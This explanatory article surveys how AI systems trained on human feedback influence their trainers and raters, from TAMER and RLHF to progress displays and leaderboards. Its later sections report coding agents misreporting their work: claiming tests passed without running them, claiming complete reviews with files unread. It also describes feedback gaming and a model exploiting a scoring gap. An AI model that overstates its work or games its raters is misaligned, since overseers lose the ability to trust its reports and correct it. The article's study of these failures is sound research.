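# When an AI System Influences the People Who Train and Oversee It

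## How does a system that learns from people come to influence them?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding its actions. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores it, and adjusts itself so that later actions score higher. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the number, known as the reward function. For some tasks, nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. In such cases, people can supply the reward themselves by pressing a key, picking the better of two answers, or accepting or rejecting a suggestion.

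An overseer is anyone whose judgement is used to correct, train or approve an AI system. A trainer is an overseer who rewards or punishes an agent's actions as it acts, and a rater is one who scores finished outputs. The signals they give are called human reward. Overseers also get bored, tired, impressed and misled, often by the system they are judging, so the system influences them too. This influence can improve training, as when it keeps a trainer at the task for longer, or corrupt it, as when a rater approves faulty work because the explanation sounded confident. Some of it may count as manipulation, though accounts differ on where manipulation begins.

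A coding assistant is a language model that writes and edits programs on request. A rater reads the request, looks at what the assistant did and scores the work. How the score affects the assistant depends on the training method.

### TAMER: learning from key presses

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, set out a method called TAMER, in which an agent learns to predict a trainer's reward and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. In one of their two tests, nine people taught agents to play the puzzle game Tetris. The trainer watched the pieces land and pressed "p" for approval or "n" for disapproval, several times for emphasis. The program assumes that the trainer carries a function H(s,a), which gives the reward for taking action a in situation s, and it builds an estimate of that function. At each step it does the following:

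1. It reads h, the total of the trainer's key presses since the last step.
2. It credits h to a recent action.
3. It compares h with the reward it had predicted for that action, and shifts the predictor slightly to shrink the error.
4. It looks at the new situation, predicts the reward for every available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

In Tetris, the agent acts less than once a second, so the trainer's press can easily be credited to the last piece placed. Assigning credit is harder in the other test, Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks between two hills to gain momentum and acts about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds from action to press as equally likely, and gave each action a share of the credit equal to the chance that the trainer meant it. For example, an action that lasted from 0.45 to 0.30 seconds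 before the press covers 0.15 of those 0.4 seconds, so it gets 37.5% of the credit.

A TAMER agent maximises only the next reward from its trainer. Most reinforcement learning also counts rewards far into the future, but Knox and Stone reasoned that a trainer has already considered an action's long-term consequences before rewarding it. Because the agent ignores later rewards, it also never plans to influence the trainer in order to get more reward later.

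By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game, more than any earlier method had managed that soon. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could get the agent to play any better. The algorithm makes no update when it receives no feedback (h = 0), because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left.

### RLHF: learning from comparisons

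If the coding assistant were trained with TAMER, a person would have to watch every edit as it appears, which is impractical for a system that needs thousands of hours of practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids this by training a model to stand in for the person. Christiano and colleagues, who published the method in 2017, showed contractors two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They had found that people compare things more consistently than they grade them.

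A neural network called the reward model, r, then learns to give each clip a score that explains the choices:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts r until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, and ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the agent to earn high scores from r. Christiano and colleagues needed human judgements on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. They taught a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

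Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to general-purpose language models at OpenAI. A team of 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and then ranked the model's outputs. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and optimised the language model against it. Raters preferred the results to those of a model with over 100 times as many parameters. RLHF has since become one part of a longer process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it beside training on problems whose answers a program can check, and says RLHF mostly shapes style and preferences that are hard to quantify. For a coding assistant, automatic tests can check whether the code runs, but a person usually still has to judge whether the edit was what the user wanted and whether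 the explanation was good.

Suppose the rater sees two versions of an edit and picks the second. It may be more correct, shorter, or explained more confidently. The training data records her choice but not her reasons, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to whatever features tend to go with such choices.

### The loop

Both methods estimate how a person judges, but the person's way of judging can change during the process. Knox and Stone expected this and wanted a learning algorithm that could keep up with the changes. The agent causes some of these changes itself, because its behaviour changes the person, who then gives different feedback, which in turn changes the agent's behaviour.

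Collecting all the human judgements first might break this loop, but the agent can learn the wrong behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the beginning of training, they sometimes got an agent in the video game Pong that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so volleys went on and on. They concluded that people have to keep judging the agent as it changes. How often they do so varies. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can repeat the ranking and optimisation steps indefinitely on the newest model, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

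At Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, the feedback loop between the model and its users takes hours. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Users rate the suggestions by accepting or rejecting them, without being asked for a score. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model maximizes its reward by making suggestions only when p exceeds 25%. Collecting data on each new version took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted those it made 28% more often. Some of that gain presumably comes from withholding suggestions that users were less likely to accept, as intended.

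A coded reward function does not change in response to the agent it scores. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes a boat-racing agent that learned to collect points by hitting targets along the track instead of finishing the race. The scoring rule was flawed, but it stayed the same throughout. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) notes that coded rewards arrive with fixed frequency and quality, whereas an agent can affect both when a human gives the rewards. An agent judged by a human can therefore score higher by influencing the judge without doing the task any better, which is known as feedback gaming. Whether training on approval teaches models to do this is an empirical question.

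The reward model in RLHF falls somewhere between a human judge and ordinary code. Like other code, it can't be charmed by the agent training against it. But it is trained on the choices of human raters, who can be swayed by the outputs they read, and it preserves their susceptibilities.

### What changes in the overseer

The most obvious influence is on how much effort people put into training the system. In 2000, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues released a learning program called Cobot into LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where any user could reward or punish it. Over five months 254 users did so 3,171 times, but 218 of them gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one gave it 594 times. Cobot's average reward fell even though it was learning what its most devoted trainers liked. *Cobot* attributes the fall partly to novelty wearing off and partly to contentment, since users who got the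 behaviour they wanted saw no need to keep rewarding it. The paper contrasts this with the usual "automated and indefatigable reward source". Because falling reward can be a sign of success, reward alone is a poor measure of how well a system is learning.

Even a diligent rater can look in the wrong place. The system Christiano and colleagues built partly determines where she looks. It keeps several reward models and sends people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differ most. This should make each human comparison more informative, though on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. A coding assistant's summary can also direct attention, though less formally. If the assistant changes two files but its summary describes only one, the rater will probably open that one first and may never open the other.

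A system's behaviour can also affect the standard its trainer applies. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, conjectured that trainers expect more as an agent improves, and that they accept a wider range of behaviour as good enough when they are bored. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested the first idea with a virtual dog. Online participants trained it to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares, using a slider from −50 (scolding and a mild shock) to 50 (praise and treats). For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the passable route. Participants gave its first step an average score of 9.8 if their dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if it had behaved passably, and −10.8 if it had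 behaved well.

So the same step drew praise or punishment depending on what came before it. The researchers had also told participants beforehand how good their dog was, so the label may explain some of the effect attributed to the dog's behaviour. And because the dog followed a script, the study shows that behaviour changes feedback, but not that feedback then changes behaviour. A moving standard is not necessarily a fault. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that it is good teaching to reward improvement over what the learner usually does, and they designed a learning algorithm that interprets feedback this way. Problems arise when software treats relative praise as absolute. If last week's edits all broke the program, the rater may be generous to one that merely runs, and a reward model given only the edit and its rating will treat it as good work.

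Finally, an overseer acts on beliefs about what the system did, which can be wrong. Christiano and colleagues' agent failed to get past the first level of the game Qbert under human feedback, and they suspected this was because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. People also judge what they expect the system to do next. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 15 of 18 people rewarded an agent for objects it was facing but had never touched. The coding assistant supplies much of the rater's evidence itself. If it reports that all tests pass and she does not run them, she is rating its report.

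### Where the influence comes from

Designers choose some of this influence deliberately. Knox and Stone offered a prize of vodka or dinner for the best Tetris agent, according to the instructions reproduced in their *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). Later researchers built the influence into the agent or its display, with progress charts, rankings and deliberate mistakes. A 2012 agent by Knox and colleagues played Tetris worse whenever its trainer pressed keys less often, to prompt more key presses. They called this manipulation and warned that an agent with such power should not always use it.

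Training can also lead a model to treat people in ways that nobody chose. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a second Cursor model, a coding assistant that the company retrains on users' reactions and updates as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and it could not be penalised for code it did not write. It increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, until staff monitoring the editing rate changed the reward. This is a mild case because, although users had extra questions to answer, the model gained from a gap in the scoring and not from changing their opinion of it. The paper also reports 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages after retraining, which could mean that the code got better or that the replies became more soothing. Users also kept 2.28% more of the edits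 in their code, which favours the first explanation.

The rest of this influence is a side effect of ordinary use. Cobot bored its users, though nobody designed it to and it gained nothing by doing so. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) warns that trainers become frustrated when they cannot see their feedback having any effect, but it does not measure this.

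These origins can look identical to a rater. Suppose the coding assistant opens every reply by praising her question. A product manager may have put that in its instructions, or earlier raters may have slightly preferred flattering replies and training amplified the habit. The model may also have picked up the habit from the text it first learned from, and the praise simply puts her in a better mood. Deleting a line of instructions fixes only the first case. In the second, the developer has to change what training rewards, and in the third, someone must first notice that the praise affects her scores.

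## Do progress displays make people better trainers?

A trainer who watches an agent learn can see what it does but has to guess what it has learned. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) showed nine people recordings of an agent learning to cross a grid of ice and holes, and asked them to describe its learning. The participants readily described its goals, knowledge and decisions, but some of this was guesswork. One inference was that the agent aimed to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not encode safety.

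A progress display could help trainers judge the system's progress more accurately. It could also keep them training longer than Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers, most of whom soon gave up.

### The Tetris experiment

In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) tested whether a chart above the game board would make people train longer and better. They asked 70 people from more than ten countries to teach a TAMER agent Tetris over the internet, as often as they liked for seven days. They excluded 19 people who never started or who trained several agents because they came back under the wrong ID, which left 51 to analyse. The 16 controls saw only the game. Another 16 saw a performance display, with a bar for each game showing how many lines the agent had cleared. The other 19 saw an uncertainty display, with a bar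 for each piece showing the agent's uncertainty about where to place it.

The researchers computed uncertainty from the record of past feedback, using a simple formula that they expected to draw as much feedback as possible. They described each board by 46 numbers, such as the height of each column and the number of holes, and measured the straight-line distance between boards in that space. The uncertainty U of the current board is a weighted sum of its distances to the three most similar boards that had already received feedback:

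U = 0.55 d₁ + 0.30 d₂ + 0.15 d₃

Suppose those distances are 10, 20 and 30. Then U = 5.5 + 6 + 4.5 = 16. If the trainer now presses a key, the current board joins the list at distance 0, so the three distances become 0, 10 and 20. U drops to 6 whether she approves or disapproves, and whether or not she is right.

The learning algorithm used neither chart, so any effect on the agents had to come through the trainers. Both displays got more work out of people:

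| Compared with controls | Performance display | Uncertainty display |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 220% more (p < 0.02) | 128% more (p = 0.05) |
| Pieces placed during training | 565% more (p < 0.01) | 274% more (p = 0.076) |
| Key presses | 165% more (p = 0.03) | 390% more (p < 0.02) |
| Lines per game, final agent (controls: 927) | 1,242 (p = 0.27) | 645 (p = 0.24) |

The percentages come from *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, the 2013 conference version by Li, Hung and colleagues. The journal version has "3.9 times more" feedback where the conference version has "390% more". Taken literally, 390% more means 4.9 times as much, so the exact size of these increases is unclear.

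The displays also changed how people spent their time. Those who saw the performance display watched many more pieces than the controls but pressed a key less often per piece. Those who saw the uncertainty display pressed more often per piece, and kept pressing long after the others had largely stopped. Much of this extra effort probably came too late to help, because the agents improved only during roughly the first 600 pieces, while the longest training ran to about 20,000.

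The trainers who saw the uncertainty display therefore gave the most feedback but trained the worst-performing agents. In their abstract, Li and colleagues write that performance "increases only in response to the addition of performance-oriented information". Neither abstract mentions that the differences in performance were not statistically significant. The p-values of 0.27 and 0.24 also come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in one direction. A two-tailed test seems fairer, because the researchers had predicted that both displays would help and the uncertainty result was in the opposite direction. It would give a p-value of about 0.5 for each comparison.

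The experiment can settle little about the effect of either display. The p-values imply a 95% confidence interval for the performance display that runs from about 700 fewer lines per game than the controls to about 1,300 more. For the uncertainty display, the interval runs from about 1,100 fewer to 500 more. Li and colleagues point out that the performance group was ahead throughout training and the uncertainty group behind. But they tested the same 51 agents every 200 pieces, and a group that happens to include a few good agents will tend to stay ahead.

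### "You get what you measure"

Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a maxim from research on organisations, "you get what you measure", which holds that people who see a metric work to improve it and neglect whatever it leaves out. Trainers who saw lines cleared tried to get more lines, while those who saw uncertainty tried to shrink the uncertainty bar, which they could do by pressing any key.

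To check this, the researchers looked at which boards received feedback. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of features that vary most across the boards. One roughly tracked the stack's height, and another tracked whether it bulged or sagged in the middle. Trainers with the performance display concentrated their feedback on fairly level stacks. Those with the uncertainty display gave feedback on a much wider range, including many bulging stacks, where the conference paper suggests feedback would not help the agent learn. Within the uncertainty group, the trainers with more focused feedback had better agents.

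Poor play could also explain this, since a bad agent builds more odd stacks for its trainer to judge. Li and colleagues reply that the feedback patterns diverged after about 300 pieces, while the agents were still improving. That weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because by then the agents had already been learning from different trainers.

They also simulated a distracted trainer by taking the controls' real training records and, wherever a trainer had given no feedback, adding a random approval or disapproval with probability ε. They did this ten times for each trainer and trained new agents on the altered records. In TAMER, a stray approval for a mediocre move raises the predicted reward for similar moves, so this noise should make agents play worse. As ε rose, the agents generally did play worse, and their measured uncertainty fell. At ε = 0.25, both performance and uncertainty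 came close to those of the real uncertainty group. After the first 400 pieces, however, ε = 0.5 matched the uncertainty readings better, which the researchers take as a sign that trainers became more distracted once the agent stopped improving.

The simulation shows that a moderate amount of careless feedback could account for the gap in scores. It cannot show that the trainers actually gave careless feedback, and the gap may be due to chance. Among trainers who saw the uncertainty display, those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire had worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004), perhaps because they read a tall bar as a request for help. But this was one of 24 correlations, and it would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing so many.

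The evidence supports the maxim better for effort than for results. People gave far more feedback when it moved the bar, so a designer who measured engagement by the amount of feedback would have judged the uncertainty display a success. There is the same risk of mistaking effort for results when a rater's screen shows how many comparisons she has finished. The conference paper proposes building on the performance display with a tournament and hall of fame, an idea its authors later tested.

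### Progress bars outside training

Consumer researchers have studied much larger groups to see how progress displays affect persistence. Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006), in *The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Resurrected*, followed customers of a café whose loyalty card earned a free coffee after ten purchases. Customers bought coffee more often as they neared the reward, a pattern called the goal-gradient effect. The researchers also gave some customers a card with twelve spaces and two stamps already on it. These customers still had to buy ten coffees, but they finished in 12.7 days on average, compared with 15.6 for those with an ordinary ten-space card.

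Another of their experiments is closer to an overseer's work. People who rated songs on a website in exchange for gift certificates visited more often and rated more songs per visit as they got closer to earning one. A display that shows a rater she has completed 40 of 50 comparisons would probably speed her up too, but it might also lead her to rush the last ten. Every coffee counts equally towards a free one, whereas a careless comparison can be worse for a reward model than none.

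Nunes and Drèze (2006), in *The Endowed Progress Effect*, showed that an apparent head start also makes people more likely to finish. They gave 300 car-wash customers loyalty cards that required eight more washes. Half the cards had eight empty spaces, and half had ten spaces with two already stamped. 19% of customers completed the eight-space card, and 34% completed the ten-space card.

A training interface could exploit this by starting its progress bar at 20%. If the agent has already learned something from earlier data, the head start is real and the bar informs the trainer. If the designer made up the head start, the bar may still keep her working, but it misleads her about how far the agent has come, which she needs to know to train it. Neither effect applies neatly to the performance display in the Tetris study, because the display had no endpoint and its vertical axis stretched as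 the agent improved.

Displays can also change what people think of the work. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) had people use simulated travel websites, some of which named each airline as they checked it. People valued the service more when they could see it working, and some preferred a site that made them wait to one that returned identical results instantly. The apparent effort made them feel that they owed something in return. In a dating-site experiment, however, seeing the work made people value the service less when the matches were obviously poor.

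For overseers, this is the most worrying of the three effects. Goal gradients and head starts mainly affect how much feedback people give, whereas a display of effort could change its content. Suppose the coding assistant shows a scrolling list of the files it is opening. If the rater scores its edit higher as a result, the reward model learns to credit edits for something unrelated to their quality. She is most likely to be swayed when the flaws are hard to see, because an obvious failure would undo the effect. But Buell and Norton studied customers, and nobody has shown that their effect carries over to people who rate AI output for a living.

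### When the agent writes its own progress report

A chart of lines cleared is at least accurate, because a program counts the lines. A modern coding agent reports its progress in prose written by the same model that writes the code. Nobody chose what that summary would contain, though a designer decided to show it to the user.

An agent's final report leaves out most of its work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' final messages with automatic logs of their actions across 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and on average a report referred to about one action in eleven. Any useful summary leaves things out, but reports were about equally sparse whether or not the developer later had to correct the work, so a sparse report is not much of a warning sign.

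They also found that the more an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. Part of this link comes from how they measured resemblance, which was by the longest sequence of action types that two records share. If the agent carried out its whole plan in order, the log contains every step of the plan, so the report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log. The individual cases are more persuasive. In one, the agent reported that all tests passed, but the log contained only text searches through the test files and no test run.

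Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used the same collection of sessions to estimate how often reports are wrong. They checked 435 reports against the records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They also classified 339 such claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what it had achieved, though it had often done real work too. One agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong place and reported "Done." Users needed a median of three further messages to resolve a challenged claim.

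A controlled test found higher rates of overclaiming on harder work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review, such as a billing service or a collection of proofs, and asked them to describe the scope of their review. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the model. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, although all the files fitted within the models' memory limits. The agent claimed a complete review in 53% of those incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27%, and admitted it in 20%. The researchers chose large, tangled collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates should not be applied to everyday tasks.

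They had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but their users at least had a reason to look again. Accurate reporting and good work are separate qualities, and an agent can also get the right answer but misreport how it got there. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a research agent that found the correct title of an essay and then wrongly reported that it had independently verified every clue. Many of the automated checkers in that study found no error, apparently because the answer was right.

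Smyth and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that evaluators may score an honest account of partial work below a confident claim that the work is complete, in which case training would penalise honesty.

### What people check

These errors would do less harm if people treated the reports as unverified claims. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's solutions contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily spotted faults that made a check fail. Everyone saw the checks, so the study cannot show how much of the misplaced confidence came from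 seeing them pass.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out. This resembles the performance display in the Tetris study, except that participants saw their own results. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects before seeing the results and 18 of 35 afterward. Practice may explain some or all of the gain, because there was no comparison group that didn't see the results.

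Better-organised displays do not necessarily make people more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. The researchers built an interface that listed each question's requirements, marked them as met or unmet, and linked each one to the evidence. Twelve people judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the old one. They found errors somewhat faster with the new interface, but when they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

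The marks reflected the agent's own records, so a requirement it wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. In an earlier study in the same paper, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Of the three summaries that study compared, a flowchart of the agent's steps did worst, with people rejecting only 39% of wrong answers. A list of requirements and assumptions did best, at 65%, though each summary came with different questions. This is close to what the labour illusion would predict, since people accepted wrong answers when the process looked sensible.

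Diagrams of an agent's steps can still help. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, converted the records of finished runs into workflow diagrams and gave them to 20 regular users of AI agents. With the diagram, people examined the process instead of only the output and caught more errors than without it. They succeeded mainly when they checked several sources of evidence against each other. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) likewise found that 20 people located agents' errors better with a visual trace than with a coding tool's raw log. These results are compatible with Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' finding that the flowchart did poorly, because that study compared it with other summaries rather than with no diagram.

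Software can do some of that cross-checking before a person looks. When Yang and colleagues gave a model the full record of the work and asked it to find unfaithful claims in a report, it caught 60% of them. The same model caught 87% when it followed a procedure based on the common types of false claim. An even simpler display would help a rater whose coding assistant changed two files and described only one. A list of changed files taken directly from the project's records would include both.

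## Do competition and deliberate mistakes get more out of trainers?

The chart in the Tetris study showed trainers how many lines their own agent had cleared, but not whether that was a good score. A trainer whose agent clears 900 lines per game may be content until she learns that her brother's clears 2,000. Socio-competitive feedback shows trainers how their agent compares with other people's. Knox and Stone had already made training a contest by offering a prize, but a leaderboard reminds trainers of the contest throughout their work. Knox later tried another way to hold a trainer's attention, using an agent that plays worse when she stops responding.

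### A leaderboard on Facebook

Li, Hung and colleagues (2014), in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, put a Tetris-playing TAMER agent on Facebook and studied 85 people who trained it. Recruitment relied partly on friends bringing friends: cs4fn, a popular computing magazine, urged its readers to "Invite your friends to join in the fun!" The researchers compared four versions of the app:

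- The control version showed only the game.
- The performance version added the chart of the agent's past scores.
- The passive social version added a leaderboard, which ranked the agent against those of the trainer's Facebook friends and of everyone else using the app.
- The active social version also sent Facebook notifications about the agent's standing while the trainer was away from the app.

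People in both leaderboard groups trained for longer and gave feedback on more moves than people in the other two groups. Their agents also cleared more lines. The paper reports significance tests for the extra effort but none for the scores, and each group had only about 21 people. In the earlier study of displays, which had groups nearly as large, a gap of 315 lines per game could have been due to chance.

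Notifications raised the mean training time further, but the median was lower than with the leaderboard alone. So a few enthusiasts pulled up the average, while the typical trainer did no more work. The agents in this group did not outperform those in the leaderboard group.

The researchers measured leaderboard use by counting how often trainers moved the mouse over its tabs. More than half did so at least once. Those who did so more often had trained for longer (r = 0.60 without notifications and 0.89 with them) and had better agents (r = 0.72 and 0.67). These correlations are strong, but they are weak evidence that the leaderboard caused the longer training or the better agents. People who train for longer have more chances to move the mouse over the tabs, and trainers whose agents are winning have more reason to look at the rankings.

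### Did the notifications help?

The research team has published conflicting conclusions about whether notifications improve the agents' learning. *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2014), a fuller paper than the team's earlier one that year, again found that notifications lengthened training without improving the agents. *Social Interaction for Efficient Agent Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2018), the journal article on the same study, reports that notifications did improve the agents' learning.

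A change in how the researchers scored the agents probably explains much of this. The 2014 paper suggested that some trainers were teaching a more complex behaviour, suited to a different measure of success. That measure probably came from commercial Tetris. In Nintendo's version, clearing one line earns 40 points at the lowest level and clearing four at once earns 1,200, so good players build a tall stack with a gap down one side and wait for the long piece. The researchers counted lines, which gives no credit for waiting and penalises an agent whose tall stack ends the game early. The 2018 article added an analysis using a scoring rule that trainers might have been trying to optimise, and by that rule the notifications helped.

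The improvement was apparently small. The copy of the 2018 abstract on the University of Oxford's website still contains a drafting comment, "though the effect is minor", after the claim about learning. With about 40 people in the two groups, a minor difference is hard to tell from no difference. The new analysis also tests an idea the researchers formed while looking at the same people's results, so confirming it would take a new group of trainers.

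The right scoring rule depends on the purpose of the training. If the aim is an agent that clears as many lines as possible, the notifications led to extra human work and little else. But TAMER is also meant to let people teach whatever behaviour they want, so an agent that learns to set up four-line clears for a trainer who likes them has learned well.

### Families at the museum

*A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015) reports a much larger study at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. In it, 561 visitors, 352 of them children, taught a TAMER agent to play Infinite Mario, a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. Groups of up to four, usually families or friends, trained for 15 minutes in the same room, facing away from each other. Everyone saw a chart of their own agent's scores. In the competitive groups, a leaderboard also showed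 the names, scores and ranks of the others in the room. It ranked agents by their latest score rather than their best, so that the ranking changed often.

The researchers also told about half the participants that their facial expressions would train the agent. In fact only key presses did. This produced two comparisons between people with and without a leaderboard:

| Leaderboard compared with none | Amount of feedback | Agent's final score |
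|---|---|---|
| Told that key presses train the agent | More (p = 0.05, r = 0.10) | Higher (p = 0.30, r = 0.04) |
| Told that key presses and faces train it | More (p = 0.15, r = 0.06) | Higher (p = 0.21, r = 0.05) |

Here r measures the size of a difference, and researchers conventionally call 0.1 small. By these figures, competition had at most a small effect on how much feedback people gave and a negligible effect on what their agents learned.

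A year later, *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016) reported from the same study that competition significantly improved learning (p = 0.035) and helped the best trainers most (p = 0.01). The researchers had switched to an analysis of variance, which considers all four groups and several factors together. One factor was how many levels the agent could usually finish, according to the full account of the study, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020). Finishing a level earned 100 points, while a coin or a dead monster earned one, so the final scores fell into three clusters based on levels finished. The researchers compared agents within each cluster as well as across all of them.

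Comparing agents within the same cluster removes the 100-point jumps, which makes a difference of a few points easier to detect. However, an agent's cluster is itself a result of the training, which can bias the comparison. If the leaderboard motivated several mediocre trainers enough that their agents just reached the top cluster, those agents would lower the average there, and competition would seem to harm the best trainers although it had only helped. The bias could also make competition look more helpful than it was. And since "best" refers to how the agents turned out, the result doesn't show that people who were already good trainers gain most from competition.

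Another reason for caution is that, with so many possible subgroup comparisons, a few low p-values are likely to turn up by chance. The researchers also looked at age and gender, and found that telling people to use their faces harmed the agents trained by female participants, especially girls under 13 (p = 0.008). Relatives training in the same room also affect one another, so the 498 people left after exclusions provide less evidence than 498 strangers would. The 2020 article describes even the increase in feedback as a nonsignificant trend.

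Competition most clearly affected trainers' facial expressions. The researchers filmed everyone and trained software to tell from two seconds of video whether a trainer was pressing the key for approval or disapproval. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Among people who thought only their key presses counted, the software was right 66% of the time without a leaderboard and 73% with one. Among those told to use their faces, the figures were 70% and 78%. The leaderboard seems to have made people care more, or at least show it more, without much changing what they taught.

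Trainers did not always pursue the score, even when they could see a chart and a leaderboard. The agents' scores rose quickly at first, as people taught Mario to run to the right and finish the level. The scores then fell as the researchers saw trainers move on to more elaborate behaviour, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned nothing. To teach this, trainers had to make Mario stop or turn back, which undid some of what he had learned. Measuring a score therefore only partly determines what trainers teach. They may also have goals of their own, and more time at the task gives them more opportunity to pursue those goals.

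### Who gets discouraged

In 1954 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people have a drive to evaluate their abilities, and that they do so by comparing themselves with others when they have no objective standard. In his theory, they prefer to compare themselves with people of similar ability, try to do slightly better than those people, and lose interest when the gap becomes too wide. A Tetris trainer can't tell from her score alone how good she is, but a leaderboard lets her compare it with other people's. Festinger's theory implies that the leaderboard will motivate her mainly when her rivals' scores are close to her own. That may be true of a leaderboard of her friends, but on one that lists everyone using the app, a beginner may be hundreds of lines behind the leaders.

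Studies outside AI training have found this kind of discouragement. Todd Rogers and Avi Feller reported in 2016 that students in an online course were more likely to drop out if the classmates' essays they marked happened to be outstanding. The economist Iwan Barankay ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, and found that workers were less likely to return after he told them their rank. Those tasks are more like the work of many raters than a Facebook game is.

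Neither study of trainers was well suited to detecting such an effect. The museum visitors had come with their families for a 15-minute activity, and hardly anyone left early. Facebook users could leave whenever they liked, and notifications were associated with a higher mean but a lower median training time. Learning their rank may have encouraged a few leaders and discouraged people further down, which would explain this pattern. The pattern could also be due to chance, and the researchers did not report training time by rank.

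Telling people they are ahead of others can help them learn physical skills in some tasks, according to *Effects of positive social comparative feedback on motor sequence learning* (2023). An honest leaderboard can give this benefit only to people who are ahead. Villeval reviews workplace research in *Performance Feedback and Peer Effects* and concludes that the effect of relative feedback on productivity depends on how people are paid, how they feel about others' success and how confident they are. Comparison can also show people whose methods to copy. Chun, Sherf and Slepian (2023) make this point about employees, but warn that comparing people with their colleagues carries social risks.

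A leaderboard would also be harder to design for raters. In Tetris and Mario, trainers can be ranked by their agents' game scores, so a trainer moves up only if her agent plays better. There is no such score for someone who compares two explanations written by a coding assistant. Her employer could rank her by how many comparisons she completes, but that would reward haste. Ranking her by how often she agrees with her colleagues would reward guessing what they will say.

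### An agent that plays badly when ignored

Knox and colleagues began with the popular idea that misbehaviour is a cry for attention. Classroom studies had found that children who often misbehave get more attention from teachers, but could not show whether the misbehaviour caused the attention or the reverse. Researchers can hardly assign children to misbehave at random, but they can do this with a learning agent. Knox and colleagues expected an agent that misbehaved when its trainer's attention slipped to get more feedback and so learn better.

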